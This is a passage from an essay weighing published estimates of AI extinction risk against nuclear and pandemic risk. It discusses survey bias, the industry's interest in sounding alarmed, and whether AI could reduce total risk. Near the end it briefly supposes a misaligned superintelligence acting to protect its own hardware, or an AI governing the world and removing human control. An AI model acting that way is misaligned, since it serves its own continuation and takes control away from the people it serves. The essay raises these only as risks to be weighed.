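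People can therefore rank the risks reasonably without reliable percentages, but it would be a mistake to treat the difference between 3% and 5% in two of these surveys as a finding about the actual risk.

### Who gives the estimates

People who fear AI are more likely to spend months discussing how it might kill everyone, so they may be overrepresented in the tournament. About 42% of its specialists had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement in which many people work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This selection bias is worse for the 2026 summit, because people who think AI is safe rarely become leaders in AI safety.

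The 2023 survey is better in this respect. Grace and colleagues invited people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, whatever their views on risk, and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates. More than half of those asked also thought that people's worries about AI came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research, so the sample was not made up mainly of alarmists. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey had four differently worded questions about extinction or something similar, and the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This consistency makes it less likely that the results came from one badly worded question, but it cannot show that AI researchers are good at predicting catastrophes.

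Another objection is that AI companies benefit from frightening people, because a product that could end the world seems very powerful. Hubinger's statement came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios reports that many people dismissed it as "fear marketing". The online list *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* marks the people who build or fund the systems they are judging, so readers can take this into account.

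This theory does not fit Coxon well. He resigned two months before he would have received his Anthropic shares, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he no longer gained from a higher valuation. Hubinger still works there, but telling the public that his employer has no plan for controlling its most dangerous future product seems unlikely to attract investors, and it encourages politicians to restrict the company. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, gives a similar figure. The companies' interests are a good reason not to rely on their staff alone, but they do not explain why so many people elsewhere are worried.

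### Whether AI could lower the total risk

All these figures for AI leave out the disasters it might prevent. Some people on the Effective Altruism Forum argue that advanced AI is humanity's best way out of the nuclear age. In their view, governments have kept nuclear weapons from destroying civilisation so far, but cannot do so forever. A superhuman AI system might find political settlements that people could not, and it would have no country to favour. AI could also speed up work on artificial food, which might keep people alive through a nuclear winter.

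Rendall and colleagues describe several ways AGI could make peace more likely, though they fear that racing to build it would make peace less likely. AGI could make countries rich enough that they had less to fight over, help them check that rivals were keeping to arms agreements, and perhaps let them make promises they could not break. Such promises would remove one of the main causes of war in Fearon's theory. AI might also prevent pandemics by helping scientists spot new diseases and design vaccines, but it could also make biological weapons easier to design.

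A stranger argument for the exit strategy starts from the fact that astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations. If nuclear wars usually destroyed such civilisations, there would be nothing to find, but if their own AI systems usually did, those systems would remain and might spread from star to star. Finding nothing would therefore suggest that nuclear war is the greater danger. But intelligent life may be very rare, or an AI system might not spread. The argument also assumes that nuclear wars destroy civilisations permanently, which is the least certain part of the case against nuclear weapons.

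AI would lower the total risk only if it prevented more harm than it caused. The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons, 1.8% from disease and 2.13% from AI. If the nuclear and disease figures were for a world without advanced AI, AI would have to prevent about 37% of nuclear and biological catastrophes to make up for its own, which is a large but conceivable share.

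By the superforecasters' estimates, AI adds more extinction risk than it could remove by ending the dangers from nuclear weapons and disease. It adds 0.38%, while those two dangers total only 0.086%. The same is true of Ord's estimates for existential catastrophe. He put the total risk from all causes at about one in six, including 10% from AI, which leaves less than 7% for everything else. These comparisons are rough, because the forecasters presumably allowed for some effects of AI when they estimated the other dangers. Someone who accepts Ord's other figures but puts the risk from AI at 1% would conclude that removing the other dangers would more than make up for the risk AI adds.

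The exit strategy also depends on the AI system being safe before it is powerful. A misaligned superintelligence might well prevent nuclear war to protect the computers it ran on, but people would then be in danger from the superintelligence instead. Even a benevolent system that governed the world might permanently take away humanity's control of its own future, which some people would count as an existential catastrophe.

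Even if there is good reason to build advanced AI, it doesn't follow that anyone should hurry. If the non-AI risks in Ord's estimate were spread evenly over the century, they would amount to about 0.7 percentage points in ten years. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile if developers used it to cut the risk from AI from 10% to below about 9.3%, and if no less careful country went ahead in the meantime.
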